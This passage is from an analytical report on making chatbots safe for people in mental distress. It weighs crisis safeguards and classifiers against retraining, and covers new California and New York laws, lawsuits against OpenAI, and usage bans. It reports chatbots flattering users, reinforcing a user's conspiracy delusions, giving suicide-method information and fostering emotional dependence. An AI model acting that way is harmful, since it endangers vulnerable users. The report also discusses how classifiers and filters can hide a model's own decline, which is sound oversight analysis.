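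*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines why experts disagree. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes agreeing on how to use the rating scales, then rated 360 replies from four models on eight qualities, from empathy to the risk of harm. For a single rater, real differences between replies accounted for between 9% and 30% of the variation in scores, depending on the quality, and the rest came from differences between raters and error. Researchers usually regard a share below 40% as poor.

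Interviews showed that each psychiatrist had a consistent approach. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone and was satisfied if it couldn't. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third thought that a chatbot that has no information about a user's culture or circumstances should say plainly that it is an AI and not a professional. In 96% of the cases where the first psychiatrist gave a reply 4 out of 5 for making its limits clear, the third gave it a 2.

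The low percentages somewhat overstate the disagreement among raters. When most replies are about equally good, the measure comes out low even if the raters' scores are close. Scores for replies about suicide differed from the average by about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The gap between the two topics is statistically significant but small, and the study had only three raters.

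How a developer combines such ratings still matters. Suppose one reply scores 5, 5 and 2, and another 4, 4 and 3. Averaging favors the first reply, 4.0 to 3.67, although one psychiatrist considers it poor. Ranking replies by their lowest score favors the second. Choosing between the two methods means deciding how much risk to accept, and training builds that decision into the model. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that preserve the disagreement and learn from it. That would help a developer see which replies divide experts, but the chatbot still has to send the user one reply.

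Raters agree more when the questions are more specific. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes criteria for replies to people with symptoms of psychosis, developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. Human raters using the criteria reached substantial agreement. Because the researchers left expert raters to future work, this shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but not whether clinicians in general would accept them. The support workers in the Oxford study also mostly agreed when asked only to name the weakest acceptable response. Experts may find it easier to agree on a minimum than on what makes a reply excellent.

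The industry hasn't settled on a minimum either. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) prepared a workshop for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, attended by more than 50 people, including staff from leading AI companies, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. *AI and Suicide Prevention* reports that companies lack a common position on how to identify risk, what an appropriate reply is, when to involve a human service and how to measure success. Fear of lawsuits and competition limits what the companies share. As a result, OpenAI's 92% and Anthropic's 86% come from different tests with different pass marks, so nobody can use them to tell which company's model is safer.

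### What "fixed" could mean

Experts disagree about the best reply, so a claim that training has fixed a chatbot has to refer to specific failures. The best candidates are replies that nearly every clinician would reject, such as agreeing that the neighbors are plotting against the user, giving a suicidal person information about methods, or encouraging someone to hide their distress from everyone. A developer could promise to keep each of these below a stated rate and allow different styles in the rest of the conversation.

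The failure rate has to be very low, because an estimated 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a test of *n* independent conversations finds no failures, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The table assumes one conversation per person.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | People who could get a bad reply each week | Conversations without a failure needed to show it |
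| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 12,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 120 | 30,000 |

The test conversations have to vary in the ways that have already exposed failures: whether the user states a problem outright or hints at it, reveals it in one message or over weeks, offers an excuse, or pushes back. Repeating one script 3,000 times would establish the failure rate only for that script. Some conversations should be variations that the developers didn't train on. The tests should also include harmless conversations, since a model could otherwise pass by treating every user as unwell.

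Real conversations would make the best test, but it is hard to collect enough of them. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash and found that everyone at risk had received crisis resources. That puts the failure rate among all conversations below 0.5%. But only six of the 600 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% among the people who needed help. To find 3,000 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT's ordinary traffic, an auditor would have to search the conversations of about two million users, which only OpenAI or someone it gives access to could do.

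Testers would need to examine the model on its own, to see whether training removed the tendency, and inside the finished product, to see what users receive. If only the product passes, it passes because of the safeguards, and the company can't yet withdraw them.

A model that passed all of this might still not leave people better off, because every result so far measures what chatbots write. Anthropic has proposed interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude to learn what they did next. A study could do this with people in distress who had used either the old or the new version of a model. Comparing the two groups could show whether better replies prevent harm, but the study would have to finish before the company replaced the new version.

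## Whether safeguards delay or hasten the training fix

If a training fix is six months away, a safeguard that prevents 25% of the harm but adds side effects equal to 5% of it is worth adding as long as it delays the fix by less than about six and a half weeks. Whether safeguards cause that much delay, or any, is a separate question. They could take staff and computing away from training, or calm the users, courts and journalists who push companies to retrain. They could also create false assurance, where people trust a safeguard more than its performance warrants. But safeguards also produce records and definitions that developers can use in training, so the fix could arrive sooner, making *d*, the number of weeks of delay, negative.

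### Competition for staff and computing

A safeguard takes resources from training only if both need something the company can't quickly get more of. Parental controls mostly need app developers, who wouldn't otherwise be designing reward signals. A classifier that detects delusions needs people who can train models and clinicians who can describe a delusion, and so does retraining.

Suppose 20 specialists need 26 weeks to retrain a model. If five of them spend eight weeks building a safeguard and then return, the fix arrives two weeks late. If two of the five stay on permanently to maintain the safeguard, the fix arrives about four weeks late. A safeguard that prevents a quarter of the harm would be worth either delay. If it prevented only a tenth, the same side effects would cancel half its benefit, and it would justify a delay of only about ten days.

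OpenAI's announcements from August and September 2025 give no staffing or computing figures, so outsiders can't put real numbers into this example. The announcements do show that work on safeguards and work on training share clinicians. More than 90 physicians had advised the company on mental health, and OpenAI said their input informed "model training, and other interventions." It was also adding clinicians to its network, so a shortage of them probably wasn't delaying the training.

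New products may compete with training fixes more than safeguards do. In October 2026 complaints that Bernard and Hendrix summarize, eight state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing to safety research, and of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. The attorneys general point to the pace of releases, not to crisis safeguards, but their allegations are unproven, and the pledge covered safety research in general rather than training fixes specifically.

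Smaller companies have fewer resources to spare. A California Assembly analysis of Adam's Law, a child safety bill that has since become law, records the American Innovators Network's objection that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The objection is fair as a point about cost but weaker as an argument that safeguards delay the training fix. A startup that rents its model from a larger developer usually can't change how that developer trains it, so the startup's spending on safeguards takes little from the fix.

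### Pressure from users, courts and the press

Safeguards can delay retraining by reducing pressure only if that pressure speeds up retraining and the safeguards reduce the pressure by more than they reduce the harm. There is some evidence that OpenAI responds to pressure. In August 2025, it said it had planned to write about users in distress after its next major update, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had persuaded it to do so sooner. It is unknown whether those cases also sped up the training.

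California offers a partial test of whether a modest safeguard reduces the pressure for stronger measures. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* quotes James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, who called it "basically a Nothing Burger" after heavy industry lobbying. A stronger bill was still awaiting Newsom's decision. Critics had reason to fear that the weaker law would become an excuse not to go further, and when legislators took up Adam's Law the next year, the industry group TechNet did object that the new bill overlapped with SB 243.

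The objection did not stop Adam's Law, which passed by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it 11 months after SB 243. Lawsuits multiplied after OpenAI added safeguards and retrained its default model in the autumn of 2025. Pressure might have grown even faster without these measures, but a large calming effect is hard to reconcile with what happened that year.

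OpenAI has defended itself in the Raine case by pointing to the chatbot's many referrals. If judges or juries accept referrals as a sufficient defense, the company will have less reason to improve what the chatbot writes before and after a referral.

### False assurance

Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT in 2026 and found that it often failed to alert parents or refer teenagers to help. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that the product "could give parents false confidence in guardrails that frequently don't work." The name may add to the problem, because a parent could reasonably take "ChatGPT for Teens" to be a different chatbot rather than the existing one with added safeguards. The institute found that the chatbot still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person, which OpenAI's written rules for its models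 are meant to curb.

The warning is about what parents will believe, but the tests measured only the product. If parents do trust the safeguard too much, more teenagers will use the chatbot without supervision, which first increases *c*, the harm the safeguard adds. The false assurance increases *d* only if it also weakens the effort to retrain, either because parents stop complaining or because managers are reassured too.

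Managers who track only the finished product could miss a decline in the underlying model. In a hypothetical case, a model gives a bad reply in 10% of high-stakes conversations and a filter stops 80% of those replies, so users see a bad reply in 2% of these conversations. The next model gives a bad reply in 14% of them, but with the same filter users see one in only 2.8%. The managers see a rise of less than one percentage point, although the model now gives bad replies 40% more often. A company can avoid this by also testing the model without the filter, as Anthropic has done in tests that leave out its usual system prompt.

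Advertising a safeguard also carries a legal risk that discourages complacency. The eight states sued under consumer laws, and *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarizes their allegation as marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. If the states win, companies will have to pay when their products don't behave as promised. They could avoid this by promising less, so a victory for the states wouldn't guarantee better training.

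### How safeguards could speed up training

The conversations a detector flags can show developers where a model goes wrong, provided someone reads them and the company is allowed to use them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mostly about violence, describes trained reviewers who assess flagged conversations in context. The company writes that it strengthens both its models and its detection "in response to observed usage," but doesn't say that it trains on flagged conversations. Anthropic's retraining against sycophancy is a clearer example, because it started from failures that an automated grader had found in real conversations.

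Developers can also fail to act on flags, as the Raine family alleges happened with their son's messages. Even when developers do read them, flags overrepresent the failures that are easiest to detect. Suppose explicit crises and slowly growing delusions are equally common, and a detector finds 90% of the crises and 10% of the delusions. Nine tenths of the conversations it flags will then concern crises. A developer who wants to address the delusions has to read conversations that nobody flagged.

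Adam's Law will require companies to keep some of this evidence. When an operator has alerted a parent to an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. The law also restricts the use of children's personal information, except where necessary to protect users' safety. It is unclear from the text whether that exception would cover training a model on a child's conversation.

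Safeguards and training can use the same descriptions of bad replies. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in order to penalize it when training GPT-5, and a company could use the same scoring to monitor a finished product. But many crisis detectors label the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, so a developer may know that a message is suicidal and still not know which of two replies to reward. Training therefore benefits most from a detailed description of acceptable and unacceptable replies, which a company can skip if it builds only a suicide-risk classifier.

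OpenAI quickly rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which gave it more than three months to prepare a model trained with a penalty for sycophancy. Without the rollback, OpenAI would have had to leave the faulty version in use for those months or rush the retraining.

A safeguard that relieves the immediate problem gives engineers time to fix the training, but it can also give managers an excuse to move on. Whether the fix comes sooner or later depends on how the company uses that time. In OpenAI's case, the company had publicly promised new sycophancy tests, and it later changed its training. A public promise like this gives outsiders something to check after the immediate problem is gone.

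### OpenAI's work from August to October 2025

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI admitted that parts of its models' safety training may degrade in long conversations. It was already adjusting the thresholds of the classifiers that block harmful content and working on an update to GPT-5 that would help ground people who were losing touch with reality. A week later, it announced a 120-day effort that included the router and parental controls. By the end of September, parents could use the controls and OpenAI was testing the router. On October 3, 38 days after the admission, OpenAI released the retrained version of GPT-5 Instant, its default model.

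The safeguards didn't prevent the retraining, which ran at the same time. But OpenAI had begun the update before it announced the router, so the 38 days don't measure how long the fix took, and the safeguards can't be credited with starting it. Retraining was also a continuing effort, since OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 already gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Without the work on the router, the October version might have been ready in mid-September, or on the same day. A company with less money might have had to choose between safeguards and retraining.

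The router reached users only days before the retrained model did, although safeguards are usually assumed to arrive much sooner than training fixes. So it had almost no time to protect people on the default model before the retraining. It was more useful for people who had chosen older models such as GPT-4o, which the October retraining didn't change. The parental alerts also remained useful after the retraining.

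### What the new laws require

Lawmakers can affect *d* by setting a deadline for one kind of remedy and leaving the other to the company's judgment. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives the text of California's first law, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the text of Adam's Law. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) contains New York's crisis protocol, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) contains the state's reminders.

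| | California SB 243 | New York's companion law | Adam's Law (California SB 1119) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Signed October 13, 2025; yearly reports begin July 2027 | In force since November 5, 2025 | Signed September 10, 2026; main duties begin July 1, 2027 |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol that includes crisis referrals | Reasonable efforts to detect and address risk, including crisis referrals | Crisis referrals for children, plus a parental alert or direct helpline access if a threat is credible and imminent |
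| Notice that the chatbot is AI | For anyone it could mislead, and every three hours for known minors | At the start, up to once a day, and every three hours in long sessions | Periodic reminders for children in long sessions |
| Other duties | Yearly count of crisis referrals | | Age checks, time limits, risk assessments and audits |
| Enforcement | Suits by people injured by a violation | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, and suits by harmed children or their parents |

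California defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives humanlike answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Because this definition depends on what a system can do, it may cover general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as products sold as companions. Mitrani writes in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that New York's law covers systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalized conversation.

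Most of these duties concern measures that a regulator can see. Such measures are easier to enforce, but they can be a poor guide to safety. An official can check in minutes whether a company has published a crisis protocol, but needs thousands of varied conversations to check whether a model has lost a harmful tendency.

The yearly count of referrals in SB 243 is an example. The two hypothetical ChatGPT detectors described earlier find the same number of people at risk, but the one with more false alarms would produce nearly five times as many referrals. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the chatbot's other replies. SB 243 does require companies to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, which could make the reports more informative if regulators ask how well those methods work.

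Adam's Law regulates the model's behavior in more detail, requiring reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving children 14 kinds of reply. These include flattery out of proportion to the context, encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, claims to be conscious, and anything that discourages a child from telling an adult about a safety concern. The law leaves the choice of remedy open, so a company could comply by retraining the model, adding a filter or doing both. This flexibility suits a problem whose causes researchers still dispute.

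Some of the visible duties are also more flexible than summaries suggest. A company may skip the age check if it gives every user the protections meant for children. When a child is in imminent danger, the company may offer direct access to a helpline instead of alerting a parent, and it may alert a parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child. This partly addresses the worry that alerts will reach a violent or hostile parent. But if the company knows that a child has already seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

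Adam's Law deletes SB 243's specific duties toward known minors, such as the reminder every three hours. California laws usually take effect on January 1, and Adam's Law sets no later date for the deletion, so those duties appear to end six months before their replacements begin.

### How the laws could affect the training schedule

One provision of Adam's Law could delay a training fix directly. From July 2027, an operator must complete and document a risk assessment before it releases a new or "substantially modified" chatbot to the public in California. A substantial modification includes any update that materially changes how the chatbot performs, which would probably cover a model retrained to stop flattering people. If an assessment took three weeks and the operator started it only when the model was ready, each such fix would reach users three weeks later.

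The company can shorten that delay by doing the assessment during its final tests, and it can use one assessment for several comparable chatbots. A release needs a full independent audit first only if the assessment finds an increased risk to children, so a genuine improvement should avoid that step. The section makes no exception for urgent repairs, though a company that restored an older version could presumably rely on its earlier assessment.

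The same requirement could stop a faulty update before anyone needs a fix. OpenAI launched the faulty GPT-4o update without a release test for sycophancy. Adam's Law requires the operator to report how it evaluated each covered harm, including severe psychological harm to a child. Those evaluations might have caught the sycophancy, depending on the tests OpenAI chose, but the company would have had to explain its tests.

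Penalties also affect how much companies spend on each remedy. New York can fine a company up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a full year. The software engineer Justin Angel guessed that making a commercial chatbot safe for emotional support would cost $100 million, about twenty times as much. For a leading company, the cheapest response is to add the required notices. Adam's Law allows up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a single violation affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million for negligence or $150 million for intent, enough to make better training look like a reasonable investment.

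Individuals can't sue under New York's law, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California's law allows them to sue, and even without a chatbot statute, families can claim that a company designed a dangerous product.

### Lawsuits over the model's design

Product liability law lets people recover damages for harm caused by a defective product, and a design-defect claim concerns a danger built into every copy, such as a car's badly placed fuel tank. Plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases argue that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design." National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains their claim as being that a system optimized to please and validate users can have catastrophic effects on vulnerable people. That claim is about the reward used in training, so adding a crisis banner would do little to answer it.

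The plaintiffs also complain of missing safety features, however, and Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards were insufficient to protect Mathias Habib. A court could decide that OpenAI should have trained the model differently or put better protections around the same model. Design-defect claims therefore give companies a reason to improve training, which the referral laws mostly don't, but they don't force companies to do so.

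The strength of that reason depends partly on whether a chatbot counts as a product. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in the coordinated cases as a "software based service," and product liability traditionally doesn't apply to services. In the best-known early ruling, in May 2025, a federal court in Florida let design-defect and failure-to-warn claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the death of a 14-year-old boy. National Law Review reads the decision as treating the chatbot as a product for those claims, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so the case can't resolve the disagreement.

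Later decisions in the OpenAI cases have been about procedure. The Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), signed on February 3, grouped suits including those of the Raine family and Allan Brooks. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports an April 13 federal ruling in a case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT fed his belief that people were conspiring against him. Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the suit to continue alongside a related one in state court. Courthouse News reported that the claims include defective design, but the judge was deciding only whether two courts could hear the cases at once.

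In October 2026 OpenAI asked another federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked for dismissal again, according to a November 25 report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

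Even a court that treats a chatbot as a product may limit which harms count. According to Mondaq, a New York federal court dismissed addiction claims in a gambling case, *De Leon v. DraftKings*, because New York law required a physical injury. If courts applied that rule to chatbots, they could dismiss a product liability claim from someone who lost his job and friends because of a delusion but was not physically injured. Safeguards have the most trouble detecting harms of this kind.

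### How strong the delay objection is

It is plausible that safeguards delay training fixes, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The claim is most credible when safeguards take up much of a small team's time, especially if a statute sets a date for the safeguard and none for the retraining. Companies preparing for July 2027 may be in that position. The claim that safeguards relieve outside pressure has weaker support, because the number of laws and lawsuits kept growing after companies added them. False assurance is a reasonable worry for parents, but its effect on training schedules is still conjecture.

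For a simple measure, such as adding a crisis referral when the model has already recognized distress, *d* should be close to zero, so the objection gives almost no reason to wait. For an age-checking system or a new classifier, a company should estimate the delay before starting work. It could publish the planned date of the next training fix, record which specialists move to the safeguard, and report whether the date slips. Those records would show whether a particular safeguard had delayed the fix, which cannot be determined from the public dates from 2025.

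## Combining the two, and restricting use when neither is enough

Many people reject the choice between safeguards and training, because a classifier and a well-trained model can each catch what the other misses. Engineers call this defense in depth. The chance that both layers miss a person at risk is

P(both miss) = P(classifier misses) × P(model misses, given that the classifier missed)

Suppose a classifier misses 15% of people at risk and the model, on its own, misses 5%. If the misses are unrelated, both layers fail for 0.75% of them. But if the classifier also misses everyone the model misses, both fail for 5%, and the classifier adds nothing. The combined miss rate therefore depends on how well the model handles the cases the classifier misses.

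### What the Ash audit measured

*Beyond Simulations* measured performance in real conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash. Ash's classifier works without using the model's replies and shows its own banner, so the classifier or the model can direct the user to help when the other fails.

The researchers randomly chose 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. That was too many for clinicians to read, so a language model screened each one four times and marked 800 as possibly involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's classifier had flagged 456 of those 800. Psychologists read the rest and confirmed 80 real cases that the classifier had missed. Ash's model had given crisis resources in 77 of them. In the other three, neither the classifier nor the model had directed the user to crisis resources. All three involved self-harm without confirmed suicidal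 thoughts. In one, Ash had persuaded the user to contact another person but hadn't given a hotline.

If all 456 flags were correct, 536 people were at risk, of whom the classifier missed about 15% and both layers missed about 0.6%. Nobody checked the flags, and both percentages would be higher if some were false alarms.

| Share of the 456 flags that were real cases | Missed by the classifier | Missed by both layers |
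| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 15% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 26% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 41% | 1.5% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. The psychologists read conversations that only the screening model had marked, and about 23% of those were real cases. Flags were probably right more often when the classifier had also marked the conversation.

The screening model could also have missed people. It had marked all six real cases in the separate sample of 600 conversations, but with so few cases its true recall could be as low as 54%, which would put the number of people missed by both layers at five or six instead of three. Everyone in the audit had agreed to share their data, and people who refuse may write differently. The audit also counted any reply with a crisis resource as a success, whatever else the reply contained. Employees of Ash's maker wrote most of the paper.

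The classifier's contribution is harder to measure because the paper doesn't report how often the model gave crisis resources in the 456 flagged conversations. If the model failed at the same rate there as in the other 80, it would have missed about 20 of the 536 people on its own, and the classifier cut that to three. The classifier probably found the more explicit cases, which the model would also have handled better, so it may have prevented fewer misses than that.

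The 0.6% also would not carry over to a general chatbot. If such a chatbot failed to refer 35% of the people Ash's classifier missed, matching the failure rate in Scale AI's tests, about 5% of everyone at risk would get no referral, roughly nine times Ash's rate. Most of the protection in Ash's result comes from a model its makers trained for the purpose.

How the layers are arranged also matters. With a router, the safer model replies only if the detector flags the person as at risk. If the detector catches 85% of at-risk people and the safer model responds well to 96% of those, about 82% of at-risk people get a good reply from it. The original model answers the other 15%, so improving the safer model doesn't help them. If two layers had the same success rates but worked separately, and their misses were unrelated, at least one would succeed for more than 99% of at-risk people.

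### Blind spots that layers share

One Ash user had explained a private code of shapes and colors that stood for self-harm and for how close the user was to it. Later, the user wrote only in this code. The classifier missed these messages because they never mentioned self-harm. Combining layers worked here because the model could still interpret the code, and it gave crisis resources.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine what happens when safety methods fail together. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion times when their failures are independent, but they protect no better than one method when their failures always coincide. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making highly capable AI safe, mostly through training, against seven conditions that could defeat them. RLHF shared almost all its weaknesses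 with two other inexpensive methods, one that replaces human ratings with an AI's and one that uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

They study catastrophe from future systems, call their analysis exploratory, and leave out monitoring, the category that includes classifiers. The specific overlaps they found are therefore weak evidence about crisis chats. But their advice on choosing a second layer does apply. A less reliable method can be worth more if it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose a model misses 10 of 100 people at risk. A classifier that finds 90 of the 100 but none of those ten leaves all ten unprotected, while one that finds only 50, including five of the ten, leaves five unprotected.

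Classifiers and training fixes can easily share blind spots because a company may base both on the same list of dangers. If a classifier and a set of training examples both followed OpenAI's early focus on acute self-harm, neither would cover a sleepless user who believes he is invincible. A third safeguard based on the same list wouldn't help him either.

Models and classifiers are also likely to fail together when distress emerges gradually. Most of the models that Peart and colleagues tested responded too weakly to scattered hints, and a classifier that scores one message at a time would add very little.

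A useful extra layer would have to read the conversation differently. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who gave three assistants the same user messages in three forms. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when each message arrived separately, 50% when the messages formed a five-turn conversation, and 87.5% when the researchers combined them into one prompt. A company could therefore collect a user's remarks periodically and have a model assess them together. This would be harder than in the experiment, where researchers had already chosen the five messages, because the company would have to find the relevant remarks among hundreds about other things.

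Clinics use a simpler method and ask patients directly. Peart and colleagues note that the Joint Commission, which accredits American health care organizations, requires mental health services to screen patients aged 12 or older for suicidal thoughts with a validated tool. Waiting for people to volunteer their worries works poorly even with doctors. In a study of 35 consultations in British general practice, only four patients raised everything they had meant to discuss. A direct question fails when someone hides the truth, but it doesn't depend on noticing scattered hints. Asking everyone would be intrusive in a chat about what to cook, so a chatbot would need some reason to ask, though a weaker one than it would need to alert a parent.

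A company using defense in depth must still decide how to divide its effort between the two layers. If their misses are unrelated, halving either layer's miss rate halves the number of people both miss, so the company should improve whichever layer takes less effort to improve. Improving either layer on cases it already handles well would not help with dangers that both overlook.

### Keeping some people or uses away

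If safeguards and training fixes together still leave too much harm, a company or a government can withhold the chatbot from some people, or bar some uses of it, until someone has shown that it is safe. This reduces the number of people who receive the chatbot's replies without changing its training or the replies themselves.

On October 29, 2025, after several lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters (Beatrice Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, Fortune). The ban took effect on November 25, and Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists a two-hour daily limit among the app's restrictions for teenagers. Minors made up about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company said it was responding partly to questions about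 how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." If the concern is teenagers' relationship with the chatbot itself, filters and better-trained replies do not fully address it.

Some weak evidence supports that worry. Peart and colleagues cite a four-week randomized study of 981 people in which those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socializing, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

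It is doubtful whether the ban kept teenagers out. Child safety advocates praised it, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages, and the campaign group ParentsTogether complained that enforcement was unclear. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, says it is easy to sign up with a false age and gives anecdotal evidence that minors still get in. If a fifth of two million minors stayed by claiming to be adults, those 400,000 would lose any protections the app reserves for minors.

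OpenAI withdrew an entire model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users protested. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The October 2025 retraining hadn't changed GPT-4o, so people who preferred it could keep using it for about four months after OpenAI released a model it considered safer. Retiring GPT-4o ended that access, but whether the replacement is better still depends on how OpenAI trained it.

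The protests show how much some users valued GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found signs of emotional attachment in 27%. Other users had built their work around it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users described it as a companion and a substitute for a therapist, while one researcher thought that if people are attached enough to a model to resist its removal, that is a safety problem in itself. Both views may be right, since a person can lose real comfort when a model disappears and also have depended on it too much. Posts written in protest can't show whether the comfort or the dependence mattered more.

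Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy through the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025. The act forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but they may not let it talk with clients therapeutically, or let it produce a treatment plan without their review and approval. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

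Illinois's ban may mostly affect products that are not the main source of the danger. It exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and the maker of a general chatbot could argue that its product qualifies. The argument might fail, because the law defines therapy to include any service provided to improve someone's mental health. If it succeeded, the state would have banned chatbots built and advertised for therapy while leaving ChatGPT available to the same people. The law also forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states," which could stop a clinic from using a suicide-risk classifier.

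Nick Jacobson, who studies AI and behavioral care at Dartmouth, told Axios that a ban like Illinois's "really squashes development in the space" (*Tech firms, states look to rein in AI chatbots' mental health advice*). He didn't think the existing rules worked either, since they gave leading chatbot companies no incentive to make their products safe for mental health. He thought doing this well would probably take a new oversight body.

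Some families want courts to impose restrictions. The Raines' requests include an order that ChatGPT automatically end conversations in which users discuss self-harm or suicide methods. OpenAI's detector would then trigger action, which the family says it never did. But the rule would also cut some people off in the middle of a crisis and make every false alarm more harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about eight million people a week would have a conversation cut off. A rule limited to requests for information about methods would interrupt far fewer people and target the replies that are hardest to defend.

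Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide, questions whether chatbots should talk to children at all. In a statement released by Tech Justice Law, he grants that AI will help cure cancer and raise productivity, but adds, "None of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old." Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT's teen version an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. The lawsuit alleges that the harm came from months of philosophical conversation. If so, a rule that ends a chat when someone mentions self-harm might have done nothing until very late, while keeping Mathias off the service would have prevented the harm entirely.

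### What restrictions take away

The best available figures on what adults could lose come from Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. The charity commissioned a poll of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in autumn 2025, and 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. The percentages below are shares of these roughly 740 people.

| Reported benefit | Share | Reported harm | Share |
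| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found chatbots beneficial | 66% | Received harmful information about suicide | 11% |
| Felt less alone | 27% | Felt more anxious or depressed | 11% |
| Got useful information on managing suicidal thoughts | 21% | Had psychotic symptoms triggered or worsened | 11% |
| Avoided a potential mental health crisis | 20% | Had self-harm or suicidal thoughts triggered | 9% |

More than twice as many people credited a chatbot with helping them avoid a crisis as blamed one for triggering thoughts of suicide or self-harm. That doesn't mean the benefits outweigh the harms, because respondents had to judge what would have happened without the chatbot, which nobody can know about their own life. Some of the 66% may have liked flattering advice that was bad for them, as participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The poll also couldn't include anyone who had died,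 so it may have missed the people who suffered most. But some of those who blamed a chatbot for suicidal thoughts might have had them anyway.

Even with those doubts, a harm that 9–11% of users report is too common to dismiss as a side effect of a helpful product. A government also cannot assume that users would lose nothing from a ban, since two thirds say they benefited. Most of the experiences people described probably came from older models, because the poll began less than four weeks after OpenAI retrained its default model.

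A ban does less harm if people can get other care, but many can't. Over half a million people referred for talking therapy on the National Health Service in 2025 never reached the top of a waiting list, according to Samaritans' *Using AI for emotional support* (2026). Peart and colleagues cite a survey of more than 14,000 users of the health service's community mental health care, in which 42% said their mental health had worsened while they waited. Axios reported that more than a third of people in the United States live in areas with too few mental health professionals.

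Long waits explain only part of the demand, though. In Mental Health UK's poll, 24% of users gave long waits as a reason for turning to a chatbot, while 41% gave ease of access. Research for the charity Mind, described in PIF's *Mind publishes new resources on impact of AI on mental health*, found that three in five people who had used chatbots for their mental health had done so in place of more formal support. Some of them presumably had no appointment to give up, but others might have sought human help if the chatbot hadn't been there, and a restriction could help them.

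In the poll, two thirds of users relied on general-purpose chatbots, and 29% used products made for mental health. A law that removed only the specialized products would leave the more popular ones in place, and some people would probably move to them.

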